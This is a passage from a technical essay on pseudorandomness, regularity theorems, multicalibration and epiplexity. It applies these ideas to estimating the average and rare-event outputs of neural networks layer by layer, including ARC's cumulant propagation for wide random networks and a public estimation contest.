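Researchers in algorithmic fairness arrived at the same kind of model while working on a different problem. They study programs that predict the probability of an outcome, such as a patient falling ill. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% have the outcome. A calibrated predictor can still be wrong about particular groups. For example, a predictor that gives everyone 30% is calibrated if the overall rate is 30%, even if the rate is 20% in one half of the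 population and 40% in the other.

A multiaccurate predictor has the right average within every group in some large collection. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that this is the condition in the regularity theorem if we treat each group as an observer that outputs 1 on its members and 0 on everyone else. Multicalibration also requires the predictor to be calibrated within each group. Suppose a predictor gives half of a group 20% and the other half 80%, but the true rate is 50% in both halves. Its average for the group is right, so it can be multiaccurate, but it isn't multicalibrated.

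Graph theory has a similar hierarchy of regularity lemmas, which split a large network of points and links into a few parts with random-looking links between them. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) matches multiaccuracy to Frieze and Kannan's weak lemma, and a strict form of multicalibration to Szemerédi's original, much stronger lemma.

Multicalibration also helps with a problem we met earlier. Tao's advanced heuristic presumes independence after conditioning on some variable Z, but it doesn't say which Z to choose. Casacuberta and colleagues describe a theorem by Hébert-Johnson and others that splits the inputs into a number of parts of order 1/ε. Within each part that isn't too rare, no observer in F can tell g from a constant by more than ε. So we can take Z to be the part that contains the input and multiply averages within it:

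E[fg | part] ≈ E[f | part] · E[g | part].

For ε = 0.1, this takes about ten cases, and a circuit that uses about 1/ε² observers can determine which case applies. But the split depends on g, so another function may need a different split.

### What training leaves behind

So far, we have added observers to the model by hand. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary training does this automatically. In their setting, a network with n units takes x as input and predicts the probability that a label y is 1. Its loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. The observers are networks with k units that take x and the prediction as input and are used to detect errors in the prediction.

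Suppose one of these observers achieves a score of γ against the prediction errors. We can attach it to the original network and use its output to correct the prediction. The combined network has n + k + 2 units (the last two keep the prediction between 0 and 1), and its loss is lower by at least γ². So if a network with n units has errors that a small network can predict, some slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss.

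This can't be true at many sizes, because the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1 and never rises as networks grow. For any α > 0, adding k + 2 units can reduce the lowest achievable loss by more than α at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes. At every other size, no observer with k units scores above √α against a network that minimizes the loss. For example, if k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, there are at most 100,200 exceptions, about 1% of the sizes up to ten million, and the best score at every other size is at most 0.1. This is the same argument as the regularity proof, with network size in place of the number of rounds.

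Unlucky sizes may be unavoidable for this kind of proof. When Błasiok and colleagues replaced networks with functions that depend on a limited number of input bits, they found examples in which the number of unlucky sizes is at least about a sixtieth of the bound, however small α is. For those functions, a better proof could lower the bound only by a constant factor. Adding a small penalty for each unit avoids the problem, because a few more units then wouldn't improve the best network by more than the penalty they add.

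Given unlimited data and computation, the theorem describes networks whose loss is close to the lowest possible for their size. Błasiok and colleagues don't claim that the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, finds such networks. They knew of no experiments that measured how multicalibrated large networks are.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a similar result for recurrent language models, which read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keep a running memory. Training minimizes the loss, which is the error in predicting the next token. An observer sees the text so far and the next k tokens, and has to decide whether those tokens come from the model or from a real document. If the observer has an advantage of ε, making the continuations it flags as fake less likely reduces the loss per token by at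 least ε²/4k. So if a slightly larger network can't reduce a model's loss by that much, no observer of the given size can have an advantage of ε. Training doesn't require knowing what the observers are. If the starting size is chosen at random from a large enough range, training a model of that size and one slightly larger is enough to get such a model with probability at least 0.9.

However, the theorem allows the model to be extremely slow. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time includes the factor (k·2ᵏ)ᵖ, where p is of order k/ε². For ten tokens (k = 10) and an advantage of ε = 0.1, this factor is roughly 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, ignoring constants.

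### Observers larger than the model

In all these results, the model is larger than the observers it fools. Trevisan and colleagues show that we can't generally avoid this. For any size s, a moderately larger circuit can exactly compute some function that no circuit with s gates can predict well. If that larger circuit is one of the observers, it will score at least 0.9 against any model with s gates.

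If the observers are the later layers of a neural network, the model may need to be up to 100 times the size of those layers when ε = 0.1, so running the network would be easier.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, avoid the size limit by fixing the function g before choosing the model's size s, rather than after, as in the counterexample. They prove that for any fixed g, there is some size s at which a model with at most s gates fools every observer with up to s¹⁰⁰ gates, to within ε = 0.1. They call such a model a supersimulator.

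This is again because the error can't keep falling. Suppose a model with s gates fails against an observer with s¹⁰⁰ gates. We add the observer to the model, which makes it much larger, and try again with even larger observers. Each failure reduces the squared error by at least ε², so after at most 1/ε² failures we reach a model that succeeds. In an earlier version of the work, *Supersimulators* (2025), Dwork and Tankala compare this with the unlucky sizes of Błasiok and colleagues, because in both cases accuracy can jump only a limited number of times as the size increases.

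A supersimulator could be far too large to use, because for n-bit inputs the theorem guarantees only that a suitable s lies between n and n to the power 10³⁰⁰. The theorem shows that the size limit isn't absolute, but it gives no usable model of a particular network.

### Measuring structure

The regularity theorem limits how many observers we need to add, but it doesn't measure how much structure an object has. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues propose such a measure. Suppose we send someone a dataset in two parts. The first is a program that runs within a time limit T and assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second is a code that uses these probabilities to specify the actual data. We choose the program that makes the total message shortest on average. Epiplexity is the length of that program, and it measures the structure that an observer with limited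 time can use. Time-bounded entropy is the average length of the code, and it measures what still looks random to that observer.

Pseudorandom strings have almost no epiplexity. If a generator turns k-bit seeds into n-bit strings, the Shannon entropy of its output is at most k bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits, while its epiplexity is hardly more than a constant. These observers do best by treating the string as coin flips.

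To estimate epiplexity in practice, the researchers train a network on the data and add up how far its loss was above the final value over the course of training. They tried this on cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates:

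| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are all deterministic and about equally short. Rule 30 looked random only to these models with the computing power they had, since anyone who knows the rule can compute the answer in 48 steps. A flat loss curve can therefore mean that the data has no structure or that this kind of network failed to find it.

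The theory also falls well short of explaining real data. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some n-bit distributions grows at least as fast as log n. That lower bound is tiny compared with what networks seem to learn from text. The measure isn't easy to use during training either. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the existing estimates don't provide a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute and could steer the learning directly.

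### Finding an observer that succeeds

The regularity algorithm includes a search for a successful observer but doesn't specify how to carry it out. Suppose g is one output bit of a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit secret key, written as −1 or 1. A small circuit with the key built in computes g exactly, so it scores 1 against the model h = 0. If F contains that circuit, h = 0 is a bad model. But no efficient search can find the circuit without the key, so someone who searched and found nothing would wrongly conclude that g had no structure.

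Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning h from examples may be computationally hard even when g is in F, and that many algorithms in the fairness literature assume a subroutine that does this. The theorem by Błasiok and colleagues similarly assumes a network with nearly minimal loss. For the pseudorandom function, that network would have the key built into its weights, and no efficient training method could find it from examples.

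Saying that a remainder looks random can therefore mean either that no observer in F can distinguish it from random or that nobody has found one that can. The regularity theorem is about the first meaning, but someone who presumes independence usually knows only the second.

### Prediction errors and activations

Even if training leaves random-looking errors, the activations inside the network need not be independent. The observers in the theorem by Błasiok and colleagues try to predict the difference between the label and the network's output. That difference may look random even when the activations depend on each other.

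For example, suppose y is a fair coin flip unrelated to the input, so the best possible prediction is always 1/2. One network that makes this prediction has two hidden units, A and A′, which both copy the same input bit, and outputs 1/2 + A − A′. Its errors are perfectly random, so no observer of any size can predict them from the input. Yet A and A′ are always equal. If the bit is fair, E[AA′] is 1/2, but assuming independence gives 1/4. It also gives the output a variance of 1/2, though the output never changes.

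We could instead apply the regularity theorem to the activations themselves, but it handles only one function at a time. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) describes an extension to functions with several output bits. For n-bit inputs, it allows on the order of log n output bits, or about ten for 1,000 input bits if we ignore constants. A layer usually has far more activations than that.

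The theorem is also most useful when g is much harder to compute than the observers are, but an activation is easy to compute because the network computes it on every run. If F includes observers large enough to compute both the activation and its model, one of them can output half the difference between the two. Its score is half the model's squared error, so the squared error can be at most 2ε. The model must then match the activation almost exactly, which leaves hardly any remainder to treat as random.

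## The argument applied to the layers of a network

The regularity theorem does little for a whole layer of activations, so the case for presuming independence there has to rest on indistinguishability itself. The argument cuts a network in two after some layer and treats the first part as a generator and the second as an observer:

| Pseudorandom generator | Network |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Random input |
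| Generator | Layers before the cut |
| Output string | Activations at the cut |
| True randomness | A simple model of the activations |
| Observer | Layers after the cut, plus whatever scores the final output |

It has four premises:

1. The weights are fixed and the input comes from a known distribution. The activations at the cut therefore have a definite joint distribution.
2. Everything after the cut is one fixed function of those activations. It ends in a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other.
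3. There is a simple model of the activations that no observer in some class can tell from the real ones with an advantage above ε. The model might draw each activation independently from its own distribution.
4. That class contains the later layers together with the scorer.

If an observer outputs 1 with probability equal to the score, its advantage is the difference between the average scores on the real activations and on the model. Replacing the real activations with the model therefore changes the average score by at most ε.

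Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. The first two describe the set-up, and we can satisfy the fourth by choosing a large enough class, but a larger class makes the third harder to satisfy. The scorer alone could be much larger than the network under study, since the Alignment Research Center suggests building its catastrophe detector from several large language models that investigate each output.

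### Adding up the errors

We have to simplify the distribution of activations again after every layer. Even if we treat one layer's activations as independent, the units in the next layer share them as inputs, so that layer's activations depend on each other. ARC calls methods that simplify after each layer "deduction-projection estimators". The simpler distribution could treat the activations as independent, or it could be a multivariate normal distribution, which keeps their means and covariances and drops everything else.

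A hybrid argument bounds the total error. Let the network have m layers, and let Q₀ be the distribution of the input. For each layer i, we run samples from Qᵢ₋₁ through the layer and choose a simple model Qᵢ of the outputs. Let Sᵢ be the average score when we draw layer i's activations from Qᵢ and run the rest of the real network on them.

1. S₀ is the true average score, and Sₘ is our estimate.
2. Sᵢ₋₁ and Sᵢ involve the same later layers. The only difference is that layer i's activations come from running Qᵢ₋₁ through the layer in one case and directly from Qᵢ in the other.
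3. The gap between Sᵢ₋₁ and Sᵢ is therefore the advantage of a single observer, the layers after i plus the scorer, at telling those two distributions apart. Call it εᵢ.
4. The total error is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ.

With 100 layers and an error of at most 0.001 at each, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth.

We can check this on the circuit in which two AND gates share the bit b. The first layer is X = AND(a,b) and Y = AND(b,c). To get a second layer, we build the final XOR gate from the simpler gates U = OR(X,Y) and V = AND(X,Y). The output is 1 if U is 1 and V is 0.

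| Values used | Probability that the output is 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Real X and Y | 0.250 | |
| Independent X and Y | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| Independent X and Y, then independent U and V | 0.410 | +0.035 |

The two changes add up to the whole error, 0.160. In other circuits the changes may have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the sum of their sizes is only an upper limit on the error.

Later layers can turn a tiny dependence into a large effect, but the bound already accounts for this because the observer at each step includes all the later layers. However, not every model is compared with the real activations. U is 1 with probability 3/8 in the real circuit, but with probability 7/16 when X and Y are independent. The second step compares its model with the values of U and V computed from independent X and Y, so measuring the real U and V would not quite test the right premise.

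### Later layers trained on these activations

Cryptography already allows for observers fitted to their source. An attacker may study a cipher for years, and a guarantee that covers every circuit of a certain size also covers the circuits of that size that training produces. But fitting makes the third premise less likely to be true, because training searches for observers that can use whatever patterns the activations contain.

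In the earlier example of 1,000 bits controlled by a hidden coin, each bit is 1 with probability 0.55 after heads and 0.45 after tails. Suppose a neuron gives each bit a weight of +1 or −1, chosen at random. The coin typically moves the neuron's total up or down by only about 1.6, while the total's standard deviation is about 16. If the neuron fires when its total is more than 25 above average, it fires about 5% of the time, as it would if the bits were independent. A neuron with the same threshold that gives every bit a weight of +1 fires about 47% of the time. If the coin's result is useful for the network's task, training will push the weights towards those of the second neuron.

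ARC's method for networks with random weights tracks only low-order cumulants, which describe the joint behaviour of small groups of activations. ARC doesn't expect this approach to work when the second layer can have any weights, because the largest cumulants may then be of high order.

Training adjusts the layers on both sides of the cut to reduce the same loss, whereas a cryptographer designs a generator to defeat observers. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, uses training to distinguish a model from the world that supplies its inputs. Gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters, possibly in ways that mislead us, and nothing has done the same to nature's. The researcher therefore accepts learning about the inputs from samples, but wants to break the model into simple pieces that can't "conspire". Single neurons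 don't qualify because, although each is simple once we know the activations that feed it, its behaviour is still correlated with that of other neurons.

If the scorer checks answers, any good network violates the premise in its simplest form. Suppose a network sorts images into two equally common kinds, and the score is 1 when it is right. Scoring requires the correct label, so the observer sees both the label and the activations. If these were independent, the network would be right half the time. If the network is 90% accurate, the observer can therefore distinguish the real label and activations from an independent pair with an advantage of 0.4. A usable model has to preserve the dependence between the activations and the label, perhaps by treating the activations as independent given the label, as in Tao's advanced heuristic.

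Two activations can both be useful and still be independent, for example if they respond to unrelated features of an image. We have to measure how much training makes activations depend on each other.

### When the later layers can see the input

Cryptographic generators rely on a secret seed. In a network, the input acts as the seed, but later layers often receive it through skip connections, which carry numbers past one or more layers and add them back in further on. The scorer may also have access to the input. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that some loss functions depend on the input as well as the output, and that their estimation method may need more work for these.

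An observer that has both the input and the activations can rerun the earlier layers and check whether the results match the activations. They always match if the activations are real and almost never match if the activations are independent draws.

Even without skip connections, the activations may reveal the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models turn different texts into different activations. The proof treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. But Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of tests on six models and found no two texts with the same activations.

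That alone wouldn't expose the seed, because a one-way function can also give every input a different output. The problem is that Nikolaou and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for rebuilding the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that a fast search is possible because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. One can therefore recover the text one token at a time, by trying every possible next token and comparing the results. With 50,000 possible tokens, a text of 100 tokens takes at most five million trials, rather than 50,000¹⁰⁰.

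Large observers can recognize real activations, but it doesn't follow that a network's own later layers do, because those layers can't carry out five million trials.

### A bit split into shares

Secret sharing, a method from cryptography, shows how much difference a skip connection can make. Cryptographers can split a bit s into k + 1 shares by using k random bits as the first k shares and the XOR of s with all of those bits as the last. Any k of the shares are independent fair bits whatever s is, so they reveal nothing about s. But the XOR of all k + 1 shares is s.

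Suppose one layer of a network holds the shares, and the input supplies s and the random bits. If s is a fair coin flip, all k + 1 shares are exactly independent, so assuming independence causes no error. Now suppose a skip connection carries s forward, and a later unit outputs 1 when the XOR of the shares equals s. The unit always outputs 1, but it would do so only half the time if s and the shares were all independent. Assuming independence now causes an error of 0.5, even though any k + 1 of these k + 2 bits are exactly independent.

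The same thing can happen without a skip connection if s is not a fair coin flip. Suppose s is 1 on one input in 100. Any k shares are still independent fair bits, so checking every group of up to k activations would find no dependence. But the XOR of all the shares is 1 with probability 0.01, while assuming independence gives a probability of 0.5.

A network can easily compute this XOR. With 21 shares, it can use 21 units, where the k-th unit outputs 1 if at least k shares are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones gives the XOR.

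Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator could track particular large parities that matter to a circuit. Here, tracking one extra number would correct the estimate. But there are about two million ways to choose which of 21 bits to XOR together, and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits, so someone has to know which parity to track.

Complexity theorists face a similar problem when they try to use an algorithm's own input in place of its coin flips. *Typically-Correct Derandomization for Small Time and Space* (Hoza, 2017) explains that using the input directly fails because the algorithm may behave badly when its coin flips are correlated with its input. Hoza's simulation instead takes the coin flips from one small block of the input while the algorithm works on the rest. If the algorithm needs to read that block, the simulation pauses and chooses a new one.

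By analogy, if the parts of an input are independent of each other, we can presume that activations computed from one part are independent of later activations computed without it. This would cover few cases in most networks, because nearly every later activation is computed from the whole input.

### Generators that reveal their seed

Some generators remain secure when the seed is public. *Pseudorandom Generators, Typically-Correct Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds* (Kinne, van Melkebeek and Shaltiel, 2010) calls a generator seed-extending if its output includes the seed. Such generators can't exist in cryptography, where the observer can rerun the generator on the seed, but they can exist in derandomization, where the generator may run for longer than its observers. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls this second setting the complexity-theoretic regime. The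 simplest Nisan–Wigderson generator, which appends f(z) to its seed z, is an example, because an observer that can't compute f can't check the extra bit.

Suppose we want to add m bits to the seed and fool every observer with s gates and depth d to within ε. In the version that Kinne and colleagues use, the extra bits must come from a function that somewhat larger circuits, with depth d + 1, can't predict with probability above 1/2 + ε/m.

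In a network, the earlier layers would therefore have to compute something that the later layers couldn't, even with an extra layer and some extra units. Suppose a network has 100 similar layers, and the later layers have access to the input. Cutting it after layer 90 could conceivably meet this requirement, since 90 layers may be able to compute things that ten can't. But if we cut it after layer 10, an observer as large as the remaining 90 layers is large enough to repeat the first ten layers' computation and compare the results.

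The layer-by-layer bound makes the requirement harder to meet. At each step we have already replaced the previous layer's activations with a simple model, so the generator is only one layer. If a skip connection carries the previous activations forward, an observer can recompute that layer and check it with only a few layers of its own. The earlier layers can then have more computing power than the observer only at the last few cuts.

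Without skip connections, even one layer might be hard to invert. A single layer of neurons can compute the candidate one-way function mentioned earlier, in which each output bit is the majority vote of five input bits. But that function has random connections and was designed to be hard to invert, which is not a goal of training.

### Rare events

Even if the third premise held at every layer, an error bound of 0.01 would be useless for rare events because, as with sampling, an additive error of that size can't distinguish a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ to within a factor of two would require a total error below 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ across all the layers.

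Cryptographers do assume advantages that small. However, *Pseudorandomness when the odds are against you* (Artemenko et al., 2016) describes an obstacle for the generators used in derandomization. The usual proof turns an observer with advantage ε into a circuit for the hard function f. The circuit has to query the observer about 1/ε times to distinguish an observer that outputs 1 with probability ε from one that always outputs 0, so it has at least 1/ε gates. But a generator that runs in polynomial time can use f only on very short inputs, and every function on such short inputs has a circuit of polynomial size. If 1/ε is larger than that size, the circuit from the proof is no smaller than one already known to exist, so it doesn't contradict the assumption that f is hard.

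For rare events, a relative guarantee would be better. Artemenko and colleagues define one in which an observer that outputs 1 with probability p on truly random strings must output 1 on the generator's strings with a probability between (1 − ε)p − δ and (1 + ε)p + δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻²⁰, an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ keeps a probability between 0.89 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁸. They build such generators with an extremely small δ under the stronger assumption that the function f is hard even for circuits with special gates that solve problems believed to be much harder than 3SAT.

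Relative errors multiply from layer to layer. If each of 100 layers introduces an error of at most 1%, the estimate could be too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 (ignoring δ). That would be excellent accuracy for a probability near 10⁻¹⁸.

A bound on relative error makes the premise much more demanding, because the model has to get the probability of every detectable rare event nearly right. Christiano and colleagues consider an output that is 1 only when k fair and apparently unrelated values are all 1. The natural estimate of its probability is 2⁻ᵏ, but if two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate roughly doubles. For k = 60, missing that relationship causes an error of less than 10⁻¹⁸, which almost any additive bound would permit but a relative bound of 10% would not.

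### One network instead of a family

Most theorems about pseudorandomness concern infinite families, but a trained network is a single object of fixed size. We could train larger networks to make a family, but they might work quite differently, and even with a theorem about the family, we wouldn't know whether our network is large enough for the result to hold.

Results about networks can have the same limitation. The theorems of Wu and colleagues hold for a fixed number of layers as the width of each layer grows without limit, with the error averaged over random weights, so they give no guarantee for a particular network 256 units wide.

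Defining indistinguishability with a fixed circuit size s and a fixed advantage ε avoids this problem. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) also uses this definition. To apply it to a network, we would set s to at least the size of the later layers and the scorer.

With s that large, though, the premise is easy to violate, because the class includes tiny circuits that only check whether two activations are equal. If two activations are fair bits with a correlation of 0.1, such a circuit has an advantage of 0.05. For ε = 0.01, one such pair among the 499,500 in a layer of 1,000 activations is enough to violate the premise.

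### Fooling one observer

At each cut, the estimate only requires the model to fool one circuit, rather than every circuit of a given size. That circuit consists of the later layers, with their actual weights, and the scorer. If its average score on the model is nearly the same as on the activations the model replaces, the layer-by-layer bound still works, even if other circuits could tell the two apart.

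For example, suppose two activations are always equal and the rest of the network outputs their mean. A circuit that checks for equality would easily distinguish them from independent activations. But the average output depends only on each activation's average, so presuming independence causes no error in estimating it.

Complexity theorists have also used assumptions about particular observers. Kinne and colleagues replace an algorithm's coin flips with bits that a generator computes from the algorithm's own input. The generator only has to fool tests that run the algorithm twice on the same input, once with the bits being tested and once with a fixed string of coin flips, and compare the answers. If it fools these tests to within ε and the original algorithm errs with probability at most ρ, the new version errs on at most a fraction 3ρ + ε of inputs. But to prove that a generator fools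 these tests, they still assume that some function is hard for all circuits of a certain size.

Goldreich's targeted generators and the version for observers with limited memory in *Leakage-Resilient Hardness Equivalence to Logspace Derandomization* (2023) lie somewhere in between. Both still have to fool every observer in a class.

Narrowing the premise to one observer makes it much more plausible but much less informative. For a single observer, an advantage of at most ε is equivalent to an error of at most ε in the estimate, so the premise no longer explains why the estimate is accurate. Testing the premise by running the network on random inputs doesn't help either, because those runs would already give us the average score.

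We would need some other reason to think that the later layers don't respond to the dependences among the activations. If the rest of the network is a halfspace and its inputs are k-wise independent fair bits, the theorem about halfspaces gives us one. Random weights might give us another, as they did for the neuron with random signs, because they weren't chosen to fit the activations. We have neither reason when the weights are trained.

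## Estimating networks with random weights

Presuming independence works best in untrained networks, because their later layers were not fitted to the earlier activations. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues at ARC used this assumption to estimate the average outputs of wide networks with random weights, with less computation than sampling.

Every layer of these networks has n units, and each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The network's inputs are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Hidden units replace negative weighted sums with zero. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

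An output's average depends on the network's weights. In a single wide network with one hidden layer, it is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. If we also averaged over all possible weights, every output would average zero, because any set of final-layer weights is as likely as its negative.

### One small layer

Mean propagation and covariance propagation carry a summary of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For example, suppose the inputs p and q are independent standard normals. One unit's weighted sum is p and another's is 0.6p + 0.8q. Both sums are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.6. Replacing negative sums with zero gives the activations A and B. We want the average output of a final unit that computes A − B and again replaces negative values with zero.

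Mean propagation goes as follows:

1. A and B each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, from the formulas for a standard normal variable with its negative half set to zero.
2. Presume that A and B are independent. Then A − B has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
3. Treat A − B as normal. Replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329.

Covariance propagation also tracks how A and B vary together. If two standard normal totals have correlation c, the covariance of the activations is c/4 + c²/(4π) plus smaller terms. Wu and colleagues use only c/4, which is 0.15 here. The variance of A − B is then 0.682 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382, and the estimate falls to 0.246.

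| What we keep | Variance of A − B | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Also c/4 as the covariance | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| The exact covariance instead | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| Also the fourth cumulant of A − B | 0.322 | 0.206 |
| Truth | 0.322 | 0.178 |

Even with the exact covariance, the estimate is too high because A − B isn't normal. A − B is exactly 0 on the 35% of inputs where both totals are negative. Higher-order cumulants describe such departures from normality.

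### Cumulants as a ladder of presumptions

The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The third-order cumulant κ(X,Y,Z) is whatever we must add to make this equation true:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y,Z) + E[Y]Cov(X,Z) + E[Z]Cov(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

Higher-order moments follow the same pattern. For each way to split the variables into groups, we multiply the cumulants of the groups, and then we add up these products. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

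Setting Cov(X,Y) to zero gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which is the presumption of independence. Setting κ(X,Y,Z) to zero extends this to three variables by presuming that they have no joint behaviour beyond that of their pairs. The extended presumption fails for the earlier example of two fair bits and their XOR. If we write the bit 0 as 1 and the bit 1 as −1, all the means and covariances are zero but κ(X,Y,Z) is 1.

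Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. It tracks cumulants up to some maximum order K and sets the rest to zero. In each layer, it does two things:

1. It multiplies by the weights. This step is exact, because the cumulants of weighted sums are themselves weighted sums of the earlier cumulants.
2. It applies the activation function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. This step is approximate. Wu and colleagues write the function as a series of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, called a Hermite expansion, and use it to compute the new cumulants from the old ones, leaving out the smaller terms.

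At the output, the first-order cumulants are the estimated averages.

### Why width helps

The covariance between two totals in the first layer is a sum of n products of weights. Each product is typically 2/n in size and has a random sign, so the products mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 2/√n. Each total has a variance of about 2, so the typical correlation is 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256 and 1/32 at width 1,024.

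Most of the remaining dependence cancels again in the next layer because every neuron in a random network has weights with random signs. Otherwise, many small correlations could add up to a large effect, as they did for the neuron that gave equal weights to 1,000 bits controlled by a hidden coin. Each total is also a sum of many small, weakly dependent amounts, so it is nearly normal and its higher cumulants are small.

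Weak correlations also make the activation step more accurate. At c = 1/16, the term c²/(4π), which covariance propagation omits, is 2% of c/4.

This reasoning fails for a unit paired with itself, because a unit's correlation with itself is 1 at any width. Using c/4 for the variance of A would give 0.25 instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore compute variances separately, using the exact formula for a normal total, and handle higher cumulants that include the same unit more than once in a similar way. When K is odd, they also track one extra number per layer, which for K = 1 is the sum of the variances. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the width grew, and the method did worse than sampling. Even with random weights, the accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on which quantities are set to zero.

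### What the theorem guarantees

Running a network of width n once takes about n² multiplications per layer. Covariance propagation takes about n³, as many as n runs, and its squared error is of order 1/n². Sampling takes about n² runs to reach that accuracy. At width 1,000, ignoring constant factors, covariance propagation therefore takes as much computation as a thousand samples and is as accurate as a million.

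Wu and colleagues prove a general version, in which the user chooses the error ε and the algorithm sets K. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error averaged over random weights is of order ε², as long as ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The basic algorithm takes time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. A version that compresses the higher cumulants takes time of order only n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n².

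The proof requires polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't cover networks that replace negative totals with zero, although Wu and colleagues expect they can extend it. The constants also depend on the number of hidden layers, L. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. By contrast, the squared error of sampling with N samples is 1/N of the variance, however many layers there are.

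### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested networks 4 to 256 units wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, their best methods had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, their methods began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimates worse.

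These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the new methods are often slower than sampling, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimized.

The results for rare events are more striking. The researchers changed the final step to output 1 if a total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. An additive bound on an observer's advantage can't provide this relative accuracy, but the accuracy was measured on random networks and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

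The estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so we can also use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 without running either on any example. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights were no longer random once training began.

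### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better methods. Entrants write a program that takes the weights of a random network and estimates the average activations in its last layer. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, and lower is better. Any method is allowed, including sampling, although the organizers expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

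Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide with 32 layers, and sampling did better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of it. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' own write-ups. Several of the strongest published entries ran the network on a fixed set of about 66,000 inputs, whose directions a mathematical construction spreads out very evenly. On one set of test networks, an improved form of cumulant propagation cut the squared error of the third-order method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs. (ARC wouldn't call such entries mechanistic, even if they need no random draws.)

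For Phase 2, the organizers switched to networks 1,024 units wide with 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error bound is right, the squared error of third-order propagation should fall by a factor of about 8³ = 512.

The ranking did change. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes an entry that tracks third-order cumulants and approximates fourth-order ones. 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the code. On 10 September the entry stood tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard, with a score about 200 times better than pure sampling. The public leaderboard doesn't decide the prizes, because AIcrowd's rules call for a final ranking based on running each team's chosen entry on new networks after the 17 October submission deadline.

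504aldo's tests also show how much dependence remains in a random network. Every layer adds its own departures from normality, and the program carries them forward to the end. Leaving out the contribution of one earlier layer roughly quadrupled the error.

### Products of random factors

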